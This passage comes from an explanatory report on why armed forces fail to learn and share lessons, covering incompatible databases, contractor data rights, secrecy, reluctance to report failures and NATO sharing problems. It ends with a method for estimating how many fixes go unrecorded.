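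Incompatible databases have been a problem since the 1980s. The Defense Department had more than 30 lessons-learned systems before the joint system launched in 2008. A shared database removes the technical obstacle, but someone still has to enter the lesson and someone else has to look for it.

Shortages of staff and money can be a less visible obstacle. The Joint Staff told auditors in 1995 that it had too few people to analyse trends, and NATO lists lack of staff and resources among the reasons that fixes stall. Officials on an Army AI project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure that supports it afterwards. A unit could then identify a fault that requires retraining but have no budget for it.

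Sometimes the contractor holds the data or rights that the force needs. The Cipher Brief quotes a 2025 audit finding that maintainers couldn't repair significant corrosion on the F-35 fighter without the contractor because they lacked the technical data. The AI audit describes a similar problem at FEMA, the US disaster agency, which couldn't share a damage-assessment model's output with its partners because it hadn't obtained the rights. A base with 12 recordings of its survey drone would have the same problem if the contract barred it from sending them to another base for testing.

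FEMA's staff had also noticed that the model struggled to tell kinds of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but didn't document this, so colleagues elsewhere who use the same contract may have to discover the weakness themselves.

Secrecy limits how well outsiders can check whether lessons were learned. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations, Insights, and Lessons* (2025) is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. Its stated aim was to judge how effectively the department collects and uses lessons from the war in Ukraine. There are good reasons to protect details of a weapon's faults, but staff can often share an instruction without the explanation behind it. For example, they can tell all crews to load the current map at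 every shift change without giving them the technical details of what happens when they don't.

Reluctance to report failure may be the hardest obstacle to remove, since no database can fix it. For *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality* (2025), Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm interviewed Dutch personnel about a UN mission in Mali. Officers in the Dutch lessons branch feared "showing all our laundry" and passed very few lessons to NATO. Commanders gained from visible operations, but promotion boards gave no credit for contributing to the lessons process, so officers had little reason to risk reporting a fault.

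### How far allies share

Allies share lessons most easily when they use the same system. Australia bought the American software for its own lessons programme, and a version runs on a network for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Sharing lessons across NATO is harder. After Trident Juncture, a large NATO exercise in 2018, the US Joint Staff offered the alliance more than 200 observations on logistics. *Why Are Lessons Not Learned* (Garcia de Paredes, 2020), written by a former manager of NATO's lessons portal, explains why the alliance struggled to use them. The American entries lacked the field NATO uses for the root cause, and some American fields had no place in the portal. NATO could have stored the entries in its library, but people would have found them there only by searching. Nobody was responsible for assigning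 each entry to a NATO body, which was necessary for the alliance to act on it.

NATO's partner countries can't use the alliance's secret network, so exercises run on separate ones, and staff have to transfer their observations between networks afterwards. Some information from Trident Juncture disappeared during the transfer. Garcia de Paredes proposed a common form that staff could email between systems, backed by a formal NATO standard.

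A common form would help with the copying, but he points out that the receiving force still has to redo the analysis because its equipment and organisation differ. An ally with the same air defence software but a different way of assigning air routes might need a different remedy for the old map. A form also would not make anyone more willing to share. By his account, commanders hold back embarrassing tactical failures and governments politically sensitive ones.

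### What squadrons fix without telling anyone

Databases may understate how much people in the armed forces learn, because a crew chief can phone a friend at another base, or an engineer can add a correction to the next release, without filing anything. Officials made a similar argument in 1995, saying that leaders heard about the worst problems at conferences and meetings. GAO answered that the problems kept recurring and that the people who knew about them kept moving to other jobs.

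There is good evidence that informal learning happens. HSToday's *GAO*, a news report on an F-35 audit, describes Marine officials phoning colleagues in the Air Force and Navy to pass on lessons. Dutch helicopter maintainers built their own lessons database, and commanders in Mali said that units handed over carefully to their successors. The political scientist Heidi Hardt argued in War on the Rocks that NATO is actively learning from its operations, though she studies crisis management at the top of the alliance, not the crews who operate its systems.

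The Dutch study also shows how easily such knowledge is lost. A colleague said that one officer who left the army "took all the experience with him". Several participants said that the force had forgotten how to work with the UN, despite its years in the former Yugoslavia. These judgements concern one troubled mission, but turnover would have the same effect anywhere.

Auditors could estimate how much the databases miss. Suppose the database lists 40 fixes to an air defence system. Auditors visit a random sample of squadrons, ask what crews and engineers have changed, and find 30 fixes, of which 12 are in the database. If the database holds 12 of every 30 fixes, then

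total fixes ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

and 60 of them were never recorded. The method assumes that auditors are no likelier to find a recorded fix than an unrecorded one. If well-known fixes turn up more easily in both places, the true total is higher.

Many unrecorded fixes would only partly support those who defend informal fixes, because a fix that stays in one squadron leaves the others exposed. The auditors should therefore plant the same faults at bases with no personal ties to the squadron that solved them. They should also compare operators who were present when the fault first appeared with those who arrived later. If the newcomers catch the old map as often as the veterans do, sharing fixes informally works and the missing paperwork matters little. If only the veterans catch it, the base will lose the lesson when they are posted elsewhere.
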